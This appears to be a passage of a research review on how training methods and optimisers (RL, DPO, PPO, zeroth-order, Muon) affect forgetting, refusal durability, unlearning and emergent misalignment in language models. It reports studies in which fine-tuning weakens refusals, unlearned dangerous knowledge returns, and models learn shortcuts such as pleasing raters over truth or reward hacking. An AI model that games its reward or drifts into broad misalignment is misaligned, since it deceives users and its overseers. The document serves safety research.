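In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at equal performance on the new task. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Both methods used the same prompts. The supervised models learned to imitate fixed answers, while reinforcement learning gave the model's own answers a reward of 1 if they were correct and 0 if they were not, and used no KL penalty.

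The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings. At each level of performance on the new task, they compared the models from each method that had forgotten least. For the language models, forgetting meant a drop in scores on six unrelated tests of abilities such as general knowledge, following instructions, programming and truthfulness. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores but caused much more forgetting, especially when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on the unrelated tests.

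This comparison matches the prompts and the final score, but the objective and the answers still differ. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small problem in which many answers are right. A network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained on digits alone. It only had to identify whether a digit was odd or even, so any even digit counted as correct for a picture of a 4. Supervised training imitated one arbitrary way of choosing among the correct digits, while reinforcement learning rewarded all of them. The network again forgot less about clothing under reinforcement learning.

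The amount of forgetting depended mostly on how far the network's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, as measured by KL divergence. One curve fitted both methods and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The same kind of curve accounted for 71% in the language models. Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for less of the variation, 34 to 58% in the small network.

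The researchers then calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence from the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also used supervised training to copy the answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and the copy had the same balance of learning and forgetting as the model it copied.

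These two tests are strong evidence that the benefit here comes from the answers used in training, and that the algorithm matters only as a way of finding them. A developer who already had suitable answers could get the same benefit from imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the ideal answers for digits, but nobody can do that for a large language model, so reinforcement learning may still be the practical way to get close to them.

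The copying test would also work for safety. Researchers could train one model by reinforcement learning, train another to imitate its answers until their scores matched, and compare how honest the two were on unfamiliar questions. A difference would be evidence that the training algorithm affects honesty, because both models would have learned the same answers.

### Why on-policy training stays close to the original model

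Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary imitation in two ways that could reduce forgetting. It uses on-policy data, meaning answers from the model that is being trained, and it also learns from wrong answers by making them less likely. Song Lai and colleagues had credited the wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both explanations on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| Method | Source of answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
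|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm | The current model | Yes | Little |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The current model | No | Little |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A fixed set | No | Much |
| SimPO, a relative of DPO | A fixed set | Yes | Much |

How much a model forgot depended on where its training answers came from. The 1–0 Reinforce method is close to imitation because it trains on correct answers, but it samples them from the current model, and it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO.

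Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that an idealised form of reinforcement learning, with rewards of 0 and 1, ends at the policy with the smallest divergence from the reference model, KL(π‖π₀), among those that always earn the reward. In the painkiller example, that policy omits the warning with probability 0.75 and includes it with probability 0.25, which gives a divergence of 0.92. Always omitting the warning gives 1.20, and always including it gives 2.30.

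So imitating a pharmacist who always gives the warning would move the model furthest, although it would probably produce the safest answers. Staying close to the reference model preserves both good and bad habits. It might help a model keep its refusals while it learns to program, but it would also preserve a tendency to flatter users if the reward did not penalise flattery. The experiments in *RL's Razor* do not test either case.

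The proof also assumes that training repeats two steps, separating the correct answers from the rest and then fitting the model to them. In the painkiller example, these steps give 0.75 and 0.25 immediately, but ordinary gradient ascent drifts towards never giving the warning. On-policy data alone therefore does not guarantee the closest solution.

This implicit preference matters more now that some developers no longer use an explicit KL penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent language models, among those trained without one. When he and his colleagues trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. Without the penalty, the proof that reinforcement learning and DPO have the same optimal policy no longer applies.

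### Early comparisons of DPO and PPO

In 2024, the best-known commercial chatbots were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model, usually using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Many of the best results on academic tests came from direct preference optimisation (DPO). Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO has a weakness that PPO partly avoids.

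They proved that every policy PPO can reach, after fitting a reward model to a set of preferences, also minimises the DPO loss on those preferences. They also gave a counterexample to the converse. A reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5 and never gives a third. In the only comparison in the data, a person prefers the first answer to the second. As in the painkiller example with a missing comparison, the DPO loss does not constrain the third answer, so DPO can end with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for the three answers. PPO cannot reach this policy because its penalty is infinite for any answer that the reference model never gives.

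This difference depends on the reference model giving the third answer a probability of exactly zero, which language models do not normally do. If the probability were even slightly above zero, a reward model that greatly overvalued that answer could lead PPO to nearly the same bad policy.

In practice, the KL penalty can still help PPO because it applies to answers the model generates during training, including ones missing from the preference data. Xu and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one missing answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored missing answers too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from making them likely.

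Xu and colleagues also found that PPO beat DPO in all of their larger experiments, which ranged from dialogue to programming. These experiments did not hold the objective or the final score equal, and PPO learned from its own generated answers as well as the preference data. Its best results also required settings such as large batches and a reference model that changes slowly during training. Changing the reference model alters the objective, because the penalty no longer measures distance from a fixed starting point. DPO improved when the preference data were more like the model's own answers, so part of its disadvantage came from the data.

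### How DPO can weaken refusals

The answers missing from such data can be harmful. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes even the preferred answer less likely.

The first experiments used a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B, a small language model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, on average. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 0.40. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to lowercase "no". Stopping training early could therefore have produced a model that gave the opposite of the preferred answer.

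A simplified calculation shows how this happens. A language model represents the text so far as a vector and scores each possible next word by multiplying that vector by the word's own vector. Suppose the vector for "No" is (−1, 0), for "Never" (−1.2, 1) and for "Yes" (1, 0). To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of their difference, (0.2, −1). Because "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, subtracting their vectors removes most of what they share and leaves a small component towards "Yes".

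| Word | Probability before | Change in score after a move of five times the difference | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.85 | −1.0 | 0.45 |
| Never | 0.01 | −6.2 | Almost 0 |
| Yes | 0.14 | +1.0 | 0.55 |

"No" has gained a large lead over "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and had each generate two answers to every request. The researchers ranked refusals above harmful answers. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model chose between them. After DPO training on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out requests were similar.

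To find the pairs responsible, the researchers measured how similar the two answers were inside the model. If s⁺ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the preferred answer and s⁻ the same sum for the rejected one, the similarity score is

s⁺·s⁻ − ‖s⁺‖².

DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it when the training data was limited to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Adding a loss term that rewards imitation of the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. DPO also avoided the problem when it used clearly different pairs, each with a refusal and a harmful answer that people had labelled.

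The filtering experiment changes the data but not the objective. It does not match the final loss or the amount of training, because a single pass through 5% of the data, about 18 pairs, takes far fewer updates. Shorter training could explain why refusals did not fall, but it does not explain why they rose.

The model generated both answers in every pair, but this on-policy data did not protect it. The procedure collected the answers once, before training, whereas the on-policy methods in *RL's Razor* generated new ones as the model changed. It also ranked one refusal above another, while reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every refusal would have rewarded both equally. Razin and colleagues did not compare DPO with reinforcement learning, so their result shows a danger in DPO with closely similar answers but does not show that reinforcement learning would have been safer.

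### Online and offline preference training

A better-controlled comparison uses the DPO loss for both offline and online training. Offline training learns from a fixed set of human choices. Online training first fits a reward model to those choices, then has the language model generate new answers for the reward model to rank. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that the two approaches have the same optima under certain conditions.

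The proof uses the same link between language models and rewards as DPO. The offline method finds the language model whose reward best fits people's choices. The online method first finds the reward model that best fits those choices, then the language model that is optimal under that reward. If the reward models and language models can express the same set of rewards, both methods find the same language model. The proof also assumes perfect optimisation, and the version with a reference model assumes that the network can express the best policy. The proof does not require the data to cover every answer.

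The researchers proved a related result about imitation and SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer human demonstrations to its own answers. In one simple version of SPIN, the expected updates are exactly those of ordinary imitation, because the extra term from the model's own answers averages to zero.

They then compared online and offline DPO on the task of summarising posts from the website Reddit. Both used the same loss, settings and human choices, and the reward model started from the same supervised model as the language model. For the online method, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and training used the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o, another language model, preferred to ones written by people:

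| Training | Model with 1.4 billion weights | Model with 2.8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model before DPO | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The online and offline methods took the same number of steps from the supervised model. A second pass of offline DPO raised the smaller model's result only to 52.2, so extra training does not explain the gap. The researchers examined five other explanations and found evidence that none was sufficient.

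| Proposed explanation for the gap | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers provide new information | Their rankings come from a reward model that learned from the same human choices |
| Online training keeps the model closer to the reference model | Both methods used the same form of regularisation |
| Additional answers make a good solution easier to find | Nearly tripling the amount of online data barely helped |
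| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the offline model when all the original answers came from one model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were also better on familiar answers, which this does not explain |

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for good summaries from limited data. Online training then searches only for language models that are optimal under simple rules, while offline training has to choose among all language models. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model chose summaries about as well as one of equal size.

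The explanation predicts that the gap will disappear when judging is as hard as writing. One test used two-word summaries, which need little planning, and online training raised the result only from 21.9% to 23.2%. Another test scored each summary by how many words it shared, in the same order, with a human summary hidden from the model. To judge by this measure, a reward model would have to be able to reproduce the human summary, and then writing a good one would be easy. Online training did not improve the score, which was 0.354 before and 0.352 after.

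Both results fit the explanation, though neither directly measures how complex the judging rule is. The explanation assumes that networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones, so if it is right, the difference between the methods comes from inductive bias in the reward model. Swamy and colleagues leave open whether that bias comes from SGD, the architecture or something else.

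In their experiment, online training also did better on the objective that the two methods are meant to share. Offline DPO had therefore not reached the same optimum, so the experiment does not show that models with equal loss can behave differently. A better summary is also not necessarily a safer one. A preference for simple reward models could even do harm if "sounds confident" is a simpler rule than "is true" and both explain the raters' choices equally well.

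### Features that are easy to extract

Language models can learn such a shortcut under reinforcement learning too. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue film reviews. In one task, the model earned a reward for positive text if the review began with a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text otherwise. In training, the word "review" usually appeared only with high ratings, so the model could earn reward by responding to the word instead of the rating.

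The researchers measured how easily a simple classifier could detect each feature inside the model before fine-tuning. When the training data did not distinguish the two features, the model was more likely to use the right one if that one was easier to detect. Counterexamples helped, but the model needed more of them when the right feature was harder to detect. In the rating task, about 5% of the training prompts had to contain the misleading word with a low rating before the model performed well on such prompts. An easier task needed only 1%, while a task that depended on counting spaces needed 50%.

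Lovering and colleagues had found the same pattern with supervised fine-tuning in 2021. Cruz and colleagues did not train supervised models, so the comparison does not control for differences in objective, data or final score. They also discarded runs in which reinforcement learning failed to reach a good policy. Their results are reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning shares this bias, but they cannot show whether the bias is stronger or weaker than in imitation. Switching to reinforcement learning would probably not help the question-answering assistant if the rater's approval were easier to detect than truth.

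### Broad misalignment at similar task performance

A limited search found no 2026 study that trained models by different methods to the same task performance and then compared their honesty, reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers did not intend) or broad misalignment. In the nearest work, Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided it while keeping over 90% of task performance. For models whose intermediate versions were unavailable, a smaller step size removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of performance.

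A comparison of reinforcement learning with imitation would therefore have to rule out differences in step size and stopping time.

Answer length can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models towards misaligned behaviour and back. Earlier work had suggested that a little training on good examples quickly restores good behaviour, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared when they controlled for the length of the answers. Length would be a particular problem when comparing training methods if one method taught a model to write longer answers than the other.

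The choice of safety measure can also hide a difference between training methods. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. It also tracked ability, coherence and refusals, to avoid counting a model as misaligned when it had only become less capable. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which bad behaviours they showed. Two training methods could therefore produce the same overall rate while one made models more deceptive and the other made them more hostile.

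## Experiments on optimisers in the safety training of language models

In a few recent experiments, researchers fine-tuned language models and changed the training method only in the narrow sense, meaning the optimiser or its settings. They then tested whether the models refused harmful requests, forgot unwanted material or misbehaved in areas unrelated to the training. Several experiments also measured how well good behaviour withstood later changes to the weights.

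### Zeroth-order steps after safety training

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, but small changes to the finished weights can weaken the refusals. One such change is quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer possible values to save memory. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The model complied with 10.7% of the requests before quantisation and 21.0% after quantisation to 4 bits per weight.

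They then gave the model further safety training in two stages. The first was 100 steps of SGD on 800 safety examples. The second was 10 steps with a zeroth-order optimiser, which does not compute gradients. It draws a random direction v, measures the loss f at two points on either side of the current weights θ, and estimates the gradient as

[(f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)) / 2β] v.

The number β sets how far apart the two points are, and the expression in square brackets is the slope of the loss along v. The optimiser moves the weights against this estimate, just as SGD moves them against the gradient.

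An estimate of the gradient from a single direction is usually poor. Suppose that near the current weights the loss is 2w₁ + w₂, so the gradient is (2, 1). Along the direction (1, 1) the slope is 3, which gives the estimate (3, 3). Along (1, −1) the slope is 1, which gives (1, −1). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is exactly (2, 1). Liu and colleagues averaged eight directions at each step. A model with eight billion weights has far more directions than that, so their estimates were very noisy.

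### The robustness gap

To measure how fragile a model's safety training is, Liu and colleagues define a robustness gap. It is the average loss under random weight noise minus the loss without noise:

E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ).

Here ρ sets the size of the noise, and E means the average over random directions v.

The gap can differ between models with equal loss, as in the one-unit network from the earlier examples. With weights of 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1, the network correctly returns an input of 1 unchanged, so its loss is zero. If the loss is half the squared error and ρ is 0.1, the gap is about 0.01 for the first pair of weights and 0.50 for the second. The gap is therefore closely related to flatness, which matters here because the threat is a disturbance of the weights.

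Liu and colleagues prove that a zeroth-order step can narrow the gap even when ordinary training has nothing left to do. Suppose SGD has reached a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. The average loss under noise may still have a slope there. A step of size η down that slope lowers the noisy loss roughly in proportion to η, while the loss without noise changes only in proportion to η². On average, the change in the gap is at most

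−ηG² + η²hV,

where G is the length of the noisy loss's gradient, h limits how quickly gradients can change from place to place, and V is the average squared length of the estimated gradient. The gap shrinks if η is smaller than G²/(hV).

This condition can be hard to meet because V tends to grow with the number of weights, so a large model may need tiny steps. If the noisy loss also has no slope at the stationary point, G is zero and the proof doesn't guarantee any improvement. The proof also gives no guarantee for a single step, which may go in a bad direction. And 100 steps of SGD may not have reached a stationary point in the first place.

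### Results under quantisation and noise

Liu and colleagues scored the answers in three ways. Two used classifiers to detect harmful answers, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3. The third counted an answer as harmful if it lacked a standard refusal phrase. The table gives the percentage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers scored as harmful before and after the 10 zeroth-order steps.

| Disturbance | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
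|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 → 6.7 | 5.7 → 5.7 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.0 → 6.7 | 8.3 → 5.7 | 13.7 → 8.3 |
| Weights and internal activity rounded to 4 bits | 14.7 → 14.0 | 25.0 → 19.7 | 31.7 → 33.3 |
| Random noise in the weights | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.7 → 10.7 | 14.7 → 14.7 |
| Random noise in the internal activity | 15.3 → 14.4 | 14.2 → 13.2 | 16.7 → 15.7 |

After the extra steps, rounding the weights to 4 bits did almost no harm to the refusals, but random weight noise, the disturbance in the theorem, was exactly as harmful as before. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it is about loss and the table is about answers. However, the theorem does not explain the improvement under rounding.

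The differences are also small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 requests, in which case the fall from 9.0% to 6.7% would be a drop from 27 harmful answers to 20. Liu and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between seeds.

A further experiment gives more reason for caution. The researchers applied the zeroth-order steps to only a few layers of the network and compared three ways of choosing them. Their own method scored each layer by how much the loss on safety data rose when they added noise to that layer or rounded its weights. The other two used scores that developers normally use to decide which weights to delete. Without any disturbance, the three models were almost identical. After rounding to 4 bits, their rates of harmful answers according to the HarmBench classifier were 9.0%, 11.3% and 13.7%. The two models with the higher rates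 did worse than the model trained without zeroth-order steps.

Rounding may explain why such similar models differ. If the allowed values are 0.3 and 0.4, a weight of 0.349 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.351 becomes 0.4. A tiny step can therefore cause a much larger change after rounding, which may help or harm the model. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many seeds to tell whether zeroth-order steps reliably help or the first result was partly luck.

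Their own choice of layers did best when they rounded both the weights and the internal activity. The three rates fell from 14.7%, 25.0% and 31.7% to 12.3%, 17.7% and 27.3%. However, this method involves measuring how rounding affects each layer before choosing which layers to train, so it uses more information than a simple change of optimiser would.

The results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were similar but weaker. With weights rounded to 4 bits, the rates fell from 8.7%, 8.3% and 11.7% before the zeroth-order steps to 7.7%, 7.7% and 10.0% after them. With weight noise, the results were again almost the same before and after, and some were slightly worse after. Rounding the internal activity as well broke the model so badly that the three scoring methods gave contradictory results. Before the zeroth-order steps, the HarmBench classifier found 0.3%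 of its answers harmful, while the check for refusal phrases counted all of them as harmful. The two disagree because a broken model seldom gives useful help with a crime but doesn't produce a refusal either.

One comparison comes close to isolating the optimiser. Liu and colleagues trained the model for 100 steps of SGD, then continued from the same weights and on the same data with either 10 more steps of SGD or 10 zeroth-order steps. The zeroth-order version gave fewer harmful answers, averaged over the three scoring methods, under every disturbance they compared. This makes it unlikely that the benefit came from the extra training alone. But they matched the number of steps, not the final loss, and 10 noisy zeroth-order steps may change a model much less than 10 steps of SGD.

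### Whether smoothing counts as a change of optimiser

Even if the benefit is real, it may come from a change in the objective rather than from the optimiser. A zeroth-order step, averaged over random directions, follows the gradient of the smoothed loss, which is the average of f over weights near θ. The two stages of training therefore minimise different functions.

For the one-unit network, with weights a and b, the smoothed loss is

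½(ab − 1)² + (ρ²/2)(a² + b²) + ρ⁴/2.

The first term is the original loss, the second penalises large weights, and the third is a constant. With ρ = 0.1, the minimum with positive weights has a² = b² = 0.99, and the network returns 0.99 for an input of 1. The zeroth-order optimiser favours weights that have a slightly higher original loss but are less sensitive to noise. Ordinary SGD with weight decay of the same strength would do the same.

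This is an especially clear case of an optimiser's bias that a developer could write into the objective before training. In a large network the smoothed loss will not reduce to such a simple penalty, but a developer can still minimise it with ordinary gradients by computing each gradient at randomly shifted weights. If the two approaches gave equally durable refusals, the durability would be due to the smoothed objective. Liu and colleagues did not compare the two for refusals, but another group did for unlearning.

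### Optimisers and the durability of unlearning

The objective in unlearning usually combines a reward for forgetting the unwanted material with a reward for keeping everything else. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept these objectives fixed and changed the optimiser. Its main tests removed the contents of the Harry Potter books from one model with seven billion weights and BBC news articles from another.

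The researchers rank optimisers by how much information each uses. Sophia uses gradients and estimates of curvature, while Adam uses gradients alone. Sign-based optimisers keep only the sign of each entry in the update, and zeroth-order optimisers use only loss values. Models trained with Sophia, Adam and a sign-based version of Adam all forgot the target material about equally well. When the researchers then rounded the models' weights to 4 bits, much of that material returned in the models trained with Sophia or Adam, and Sophia's were the worst affected. The models trained with sign-based Adam retained their unlearning better.

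That is fairly direct evidence that the optimiser can affect how long a safety measure lasts. The models had similar scores on forgetting and on the knowledge they were supposed to keep, but their losses could still have differed.

The reason for the difference is less clear. Lang and colleagues suggest that optimisers with compressed updates learn to tolerate rounding, because the compression maps slightly different weights to the same value. But these optimisers compress the update, not the weights. Another possibility is that sign-based updates move many weights further. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, moving one from 0.32 to 0.34 has no effect after rounding, while moving it to 0.36 does. Lang and colleagues mention earlier work in which larger step sizes also made unlearning more resistant to rounding, which fits this explanation. An experiment to separate the two explanations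 would have to match how far each optimiser moves the weights.

The results were different when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on some of the forgotten material. After 100 steps, the sign-based optimisers did better than Adam only occasionally. Zeroth-order training resisted relearning best. It also did better than training with ordinary gradients on a smoothed loss, so smoothing the objective cannot easily explain all of its advantage.

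However, models trained with zeroth-order methods also forgot less to begin with and lost more of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. General damage alone might make a model relearn slowly. To avoid this trade-off, Lang and colleagues alternated between blocks of Adam steps and blocks of zeroth-order steps. On the Harry Potter task, the resulting model forgot at least as well as one trained with Adam, kept its useful knowledge and resisted relearning much better. General damage is therefore not a good explanation for all of the resistance. The alternating method still minimises the smoothed loss for half of its steps, so it mixes a change of optimiser with a change of objective.

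The researchers also tested whether different optimisers had reached different basins, or low regions, of the loss. They mixed the weights of two finished models in varying proportions and measured the performance of each mixture. Performance stayed stable between Adam's model and those from sign-based optimisers, which suggests that they lie in the same basin, but not between Adam's model and the zeroth-order one. This is evidence that the zeroth-order optimiser ended somewhere different, though not that the location caused the resistance.

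The same pattern appeared in a test more obviously relevant to safety, in which researchers removed dangerous biological knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, another open model. Fine-tuning on 40 examples of the removed material tended to bring the knowledge back. Zeroth-order training and the alternating method both made the model more resistant to this than Adam or sharpness-aware minimisation, the optimiser designed to find flat minima.

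Lee and colleagues had made unlearning durable by training a damaged or newly initialised network to reproduce a model's outputs. Lang and colleagues started all the optimisers from the same weights, so these cannot explain the differences between the optimisers' results.

### Step size, batch size and refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. A model trained to summarise a company's documents, for example, may start answering dangerous questions it used to refuse. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings often cause this problem, which many researchers had treated as unavoidable.

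The experiments included Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. Choosing a better step size, batch size and number of gradient steps reduced unsafe responses to adversarial prompts from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful. This did not require adding safety examples or changing the objective.

A fall of 11 percentage points is larger than any change that zeroth-order steps made to refusals in the tests described above. An experiment comparing two optimisers could therefore reach the wrong conclusion if it used good settings for one and poor settings for the other. Tuning each optimiser for task performance would not be enough to prevent this, because settings that perform equally well on the task can differ in safety.

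Kim and colleagues also propose keeping a running average of the weights during fine-tuning, to preserve what the model learned in safety training while it learns the new task. The average starts at the original weights and moves a little towards the new ones at each step. If it keeps 99% of its old value at each step, the original weights still make up about 37% of it after 100 steps.

It is uncertain whether these methods produce a safer model than other methods would at the same loss. Smaller steps, fewer steps and averaging can all leave the model closer to where it started, possibly with a higher training loss. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* compares models at similar task performance, the comparison that matters to a developer, but similar performance does not show that their losses were the same. The researchers also identified unsafe responses by searching for keywords, which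 can miss a harmful answer with unusual wording or count a harmless one as unsafe.

### A search for a less misaligned minimum

The clearest attempt to hold training loss fixed found no benefit. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, which makes the model behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers looked for another minimum of the training loss, where the model would give the risky advice equally well but behave better on other questions.

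They varied the step-size schedule, which sets how the step size changes during training. Some schedules lowered it along a cosine curve after a warm-up of 5, 30 or 80 steps, out of about 300. Others followed a similar curve but periodically jumped back to larger steps. A third group raised and lowered the step size in repeated cycles. A sudden return to larger steps might push the weights out of one minimum and let them settle in another.

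To compare the runs, the researchers defined a Max Score Difference. It considers every pair in which run A has a lower training loss than run B but a higher alignment score, and takes the largest difference in score. Suppose three runs have these results:

| Run | Training loss | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 43 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 38 |

Run 2 has a lower loss than run 1 and scores 3 points higher. Run 3 has the lowest loss but also the lowest score. The Max Score Difference is therefore 3. A large value would suggest that one schedule found a better minimum.

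Language models acting as judges scored each answer from 0 to 100, once for harmlessness and once for alignment with human values. On the 24 questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, the Max Score Difference was 16 to 17 points, but the difference almost vanished when the researchers asked more questions.

| Questions | Number | Difference in alignment | Difference in harmlessness |
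|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful topics | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Harmful topics | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| General requests | 24 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| General requests | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The Max Score Difference is the largest of many differences, so chance tends to push it up, especially when there are few questions. A value of 2 points on 320 questions is therefore good evidence that none of these schedules found a much safer model at a lower loss. Training loss predicted safety well, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment score on those questions, and runs that had learned the risky advice less thoroughly tended to behave better.

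The result covers only one model and one training dataset, though, and the researchers varied the schedule but not the optimiser. They also point out that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or several minima that lead to the same bad behaviour. In the first case, the experiment would reveal little about whether a safer minimum exists, because no run reached a different one.

All the runs also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each selected matrix. The addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA of rank 8 adjusts 65,536. This saves memory but limits which models training can reach. Full fine-tuning might reach a safer minimum that LoRA excludes.

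### Surface features of the training data

The data can affect emergent misalignment much more than the schedules did, even through features that seem irrelevant to safety, such as response length. In July 2026, Rao and colleagues discovered that the safe answers in their financial data were much longer than the risky ones. Before they corrected this, five training steps on about 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the model then resisted further attempts to misalign it. When the answers were of similar length, they could misalign it again.

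In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the training data but kept the content. For instance, they rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets they tested.

They could also predict which questions would bring out the bad behaviour by measuring, before fine-tuning, how far the model's internal activity on each test question was from its average activity on the training questions. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Advice-seeking questions are closer to a dataset of bad advice than to one of insecure code, which may explain part of the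 effect of format.

These results make it harder to interpret any comparison of optimisers that uses a single dataset. If Adam produced less misalignment than Muon after training on bad medical advice, a researcher would have to repeat the comparison with advice of a different length or format. Otherwise, the difference might only reflect how each optimiser responds to one kind of text. The null result on schedules might also have come out differently with other data.

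### When Muon fine-tunes a model pretrained with Adam

An optimiser's effect can also depend on which optimiser was used before it. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) pretrained two language models of the same design, each with 561 million weights, on about 11 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used Muon for one and Adam for the other, and tuned Adam so that the two models reached similar benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia text with both optimisers, searching for the best step size each time.

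The table gives each fine-tuned model's perplexity on held-out text, divided by its perplexity before fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower numbers are better.

| Fine-tuning | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

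When the researchers trained all the weights, each model did best with the optimiser that had pretrained it. The two pretrained models had similar scores but responded differently to the same further training. Similarly, pretraining runs with different seeds and equal loss led to different results after fine-tuning, though here the researchers deliberately changed the optimiser.

Qu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the optimisers' different biases, towards a small max-norm for Adam and a small spectral norm for Muon. They proved that the two reach different solutions on a simple regression problem, and found that the weight matrices in the Muon model spread their strength more evenly over many directions. Fine-tuning with the other optimiser may therefore disrupt a structure that the first one built. The evidence for this disruption is indirect, and they say a full theoretical account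 is still missing.

The mismatch was more noticeable in a larger model. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which its developers had pretrained with Adam, on mathematics. The model scored 61.7% on a standard test of word problems after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. Muon also caused slightly more forgetting. The average score on unrelated common-sense questions fell from 63.5% to 56.8% with Adam and 55.4% with Muon. Harder training by Muon would not explain both results, because the model should then have learned more mathematics as well as forgetting more, and it learned less. The gap between the optimisers was smaller after fine-tuning on code and almost zero after fine-tuning on general instructions.

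LoRA reduced the mismatch. In mathematics both optimisers reached 59.6%, and in the small models the perplexity gap shrank by 39% for the model pretrained with Muon and 78% for the one pretrained with Adam. Qu and colleagues think this is because LoRA limits how much fine-tuning can disturb the original weights. If so, LoRA is a poor setting for finding differences between optimisers, which is another reason not to generalise from the null result on schedules.

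None of these tests measured safety. A mismatched optimiser that disrupts general knowledge might also disrupt refusals, and a developer who fine-tuned an Adam-pretrained model with Muon would then make it less safe without knowing. But forgetting affects some abilities more than others, and refusals might survive better or worse than common-sense knowledge. The result is also no reason to prefer either optimiser for safety in general, because each did better on the model pretrained with it.

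### Why deployed models cannot settle the question

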